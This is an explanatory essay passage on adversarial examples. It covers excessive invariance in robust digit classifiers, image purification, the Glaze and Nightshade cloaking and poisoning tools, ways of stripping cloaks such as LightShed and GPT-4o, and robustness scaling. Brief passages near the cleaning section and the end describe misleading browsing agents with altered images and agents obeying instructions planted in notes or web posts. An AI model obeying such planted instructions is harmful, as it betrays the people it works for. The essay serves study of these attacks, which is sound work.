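Adversarial training does not teach a network to resist changes larger than those it trained on. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from handwritten digits, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. A network trained against changes of up to 0.3 has very little resistance to changes of 0.4.

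The kind of change matters as well as its size, since an attacker might alter a few pixels a lot instead of every pixel slightly. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from the CIFAR-10 ranking, with limits on the change measured in several ways, and reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points. Tramèr and colleagues also cite work in which making models more resistant to one kind of small change made them less resistant to another. None of these limits covers physical changes such as stripes on a truck, so a high score on these benchmarks is no evidence that a model would recognise the truck.

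A network trained with too large a budget learns to ignore changes that matter, which limits how much a larger budget could help with this problem.

### When a 3 becomes a 5

Tramèr and colleagues show that changing 20 of the 784 pixels in an image of a handwritten 3 can make people read it as a 5. A network trained to ignore changes of that size still classifies it as a 3, an error they call excessive invariance. Ordinary adversarial examples exploit a network's excessive sensitivity, in which its classification changes although the meaning of the picture doesn't.

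Choosing a better budget can't always prevent both errors. Suppose, for illustration, that moving the original 3 slightly to one side changes 60 pixels, three times as many as differ between the original and the 5. People still read the shifted image as a 3. A designer has to decide how many changed pixels the network should ignore.

| New image | Pixels changed | People read | Network trained to ignore 15 | Network trained to ignore 60 |
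| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 3, moved sideways | 60 | 3 | May be fooled | 3 |
| The 3, redrawn as a 5 | 20 | 5 | Can still answer 5 | 3, which is wrong |

A budget below 20 leaves the network vulnerable to the harmless sideways shift, while a budget of 60 makes it fail to recognize the 5. Any budget large enough to cover the shift also covers the redrawn digit.

The difficulty is that counting pixels poorly measures how different two images look to a person. If the original image shows a 3, a perfect measure would place every other 3 closer to it than any 5. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as classifying the images, because anyone who had it could classify a new image by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

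The researchers then tested the argument on a network with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct answer. They altered 100 digits automatically, by moving each one towards the most similar digit of another class, and drew 50 more by hand within the same limit. Forty people then read the digits.

At least 70% of readers agreed on a new digit for 37% of the 100 automatic images and 88% of the hand-drawn ones. The network agreed with people on 63% of the automatic images and 12% of the hand-drawn ones. We would expect the same scores from a network that ignored every change. The guarantee was mathematically correct, but it protected the original label even when the image no longer showed that digit.

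Undefended networks did better on such images. With changes of up to 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people on 33% of the digits whose meaning had changed, while a network adversarially trained against changes of that size agreed on none. There were few images, but the other robust networks also did worse than the undefended one.

This makes a different deception possible, in which someone alters a figure on a form so that a clerk reads 5 while the machine records 3. The change is a human-only pattern that the deceiver wants people to see. Adversarial training can therefore close one perception gap while widening another. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained for large budgets still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

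Tramèr and colleagues used handwritten digits because no other vision task had networks that could resist large changes. Some evidence suggests that the problem also affects photographs at the usual budget. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people CIFAR-10 pictures that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network. From this small study, they estimate that people would score about 90% on such pictures, because roughly one in ten no longer fits its original label. People no longer agreed, for example, that one picture showed a horse. A network that scored 100% would be giving pictures labels that no longer fit them, as the network that calls a 5 a 3 does.

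### Cleaning the input

Cleaning doesn't require retraining the model. The simplest methods add random noise or compress the file. A stronger method, DiffPure, adds enough noise to mask the adversarial pattern. It then uses an image generator, trained to turn noisy pictures into clean ones, to restore a natural-looking picture without the pattern.

An attacker who knows about the cleaner can include it in the search and find a pattern that survives cleaning, just as the makers of physical patterns included changes of angle and light. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers have repeatedly broken published defences with attacks designed for them. A website owner who wants to mislead a browsing agent can upload a new picture whenever the old one stops working.

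Cleaning works much better when the deceiver can't respond. Artists who put protective alterations, or cloaks, on their pictures are in this position, because anyone who has downloaded a published picture can choose a cleaner later.

### What Glaze and Nightshade change

People can teach an image generator to imitate a living artist by training it further on as few as 20 of the artist's works, which takes less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a cloak to prevent this. An image generator's encoder converts each picture into a list of features. Glaze chooses a clearly different style and searches for a small change δ to the picture *x* that moves its features, Φ(*x* + δ), towards that style. A person might see almost no change in a cloaked charcoal portrait, while the generator receives features closer to those of, say, an abstract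 painting. A generator that trains on enough cloaked works learns the wrong style for that artist.

The researchers surveyed more than 1,000 members of the artistic community. Of the artists, 92% found the changes small enough not to spoil the value of their work, and 93% rated the protection successful. When an artist had cloaked only a quarter of their online works, 87.2% still rated it successful. The researchers also tried several ways to remove the cloak and report that protection stayed above 85%.

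Nightshade is a form of poisoning, so it aims to damage the generator, not only to hide a style from it. A correctly captioned picture of a dog can carry features that the generator associates with cats. After training on enough such pictures, the generator may draw a cat when asked for a dog. *Nightshade* (2023) reports that a small number of pictures can be enough, because each attack targets a particular prompt. It suggests that a company such as Disney could protect "Cinderella" this way, and presents the tool as an incentive for AI companies to respect artists' requests not to use their work.

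### Removing the cloaks

Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on works by five historical and five contemporary artists. For each artist, they trained a generator on 18 cloaked pictures, sometimes after cleaning them, and had it draw ten subjects in the artist's style. Five people compared each result with one from a generator trained on uncloaked pictures. They would prefer the picture from the generator trained on cloaked work half the time if the cloak had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

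The best single cleaning method added noise to each picture and then ran it through a standard tool for enlarging images. After this cleaning, the median score was above 40% for all three cloaks. The cloaks still made the imitations slightly worse on average, but not by enough to deter a forger. Historical artists, whose work the generator had probably been trained on, were no easier to copy than contemporary ones (42.2% against 43.5%).

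Glaze also failed fairly often when nobody tried to remove it. People preferred 30% of the imitations from cloaked pictures, whereas the original study implied at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues attribute the difference to small changes in the training software, and an artist can't control which software a forger uses.

The judges in this study were online workers, not artists, so they may have missed faults that an artist would notice. Hönig and colleagues reply that ordinary buyers' opinions also matter, since an artist can lose work to an imitation that satisfies buyers.

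The cleaning methods in that study treat every picture in the same way. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, trained a program to recognise the cloak itself. Anyone can download Glaze and Nightshade, so the researchers could cloak as many pictures as they liked and study the results. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how the program estimates the pattern that the tool added, δ̂, and subtracts it:

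*x*_clean = *x* − δ̂.

LightShed works because the cloaks are more regular than the pictures they cover. In tests, it detected 99.98% of the Nightshade pictures and flagged no ordinary ones. The researchers report that it also removes the protection and that the method works on Glaze.

In principle, cloaks with less regular patterns would be harder to subtract. LightShed has already failed on one cloak, Mist. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that people preferred results from unprotected pictures to LightShed's results on Mist more than 85% of the time. But the same paper found that GPT-4o, a general model that can edit pictures, outperformed both LightShed and the noise-and-enlarge method. Participants judged its versions better suited to the subject in 87% to 100% of the image pairs. A general editor doesn't have to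 learn what a particular cloak looks like, so making the pattern less regular may not help against it.

### The artist has to move first

The makers of Glaze responded to Hönig and colleagues by releasing version 2.1, which resists the specific methods in the study. Hönig and colleagues replied that the update doesn't protect pictures artists have already published, and that forgers can adapt to it. An artist can replace an old picture with a newly cloaked copy, but the old one may survive in an internet archive or on a forger's computer.

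A forger who fails today can keep the picture and try again next year, so a published cloak has to withstand every cleaning method and model that anyone develops later. If one new method appears each year, and each has a one-in-five chance of defeating a given cloak, the chance that the cloak still works is 0.8⁵, or 33%, after five years and 11% after ten.

According to LightShed's website, people have downloaded Glaze and Nightshade more than 8.8 million times. Some of them may have published work they would otherwise have kept offline. Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, one of the researchers behind LightShed, says the aim is to develop defences and attacks together so that artists get tools that can withstand stronger opponents. Better tools would protect future pictures, and a cloak that lasts two years may be worth having if an artist's style changes or if the law changes to protect artists.

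*Nightshade* also argues that poisoning a picture is useful even if an AI company detects it, because leaving the picture out of the training data is what the artist wanted. This argument holds as long as the company can't cheaply remove the poison and train on the picture anyway. LightShed makes removal possible, though a company would have to run it on millions or billions of pictures.

The order of moves is different for most attacks on agents. The agent's owner releases a model, and the attacker can test new patterns against it until the next update changes its parameters. More frequent updates shorten this period, but they don't help artists, because the forger chooses which model to use.

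### Will larger models see as people do?

If larger models learn the same cues as people, many of these deceptions should eventually stop working. Bartoldson and colleagues provide the most controlled evidence, from adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters. They found that the loss under attack follows a regular pattern:

L = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. Larger networks and more pictures shrink the first two terms. They don't affect *E*, which sets a floor under the loss.

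Robustness improves with scale, but more and more slowly. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, about what people score on attacked pictures, even with unlimited artificial pictures of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ calculations, hundreds of millions of times as many as the best network in the study needed. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that most of the progress will have to come from better training methods and designs. Their estimate assumes the methods of 2024, so a more efficient method could make it obsolete.

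A network could also match people's score without using the same cues. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* offers some support for convergence, because its few recognisable images came from the most robust networks. Reznik and colleagues found evidence against it, as their four classifiers agreed with people about equally often although robust accuracy ranged from 42% to 62%.

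In the tests by Wang, Ma and colleagues, the newer GPT and Gemini models were harder to fool with altered photographs than the older ones, but Claude 4.7 did worse than Claude 4.6. The companies changed much more than size between versions, so we can't use these results to separate the effect of scale from the effects of different data and training.

New abilities can also create gaps. A robot that plans with a multimodal model can obey a note on a table, which an image classifier can't do, and making the model better at reading won't teach it whose instructions to follow. Training in lengthy reasoning didn't protect o1 from instructions in web posts either. New abilities can end a deception too. When artists began cloaking their work in 2023, a forger needed some technical skill to remove the cloaking from a picture, but by 2026 a general-purpose model could do it.
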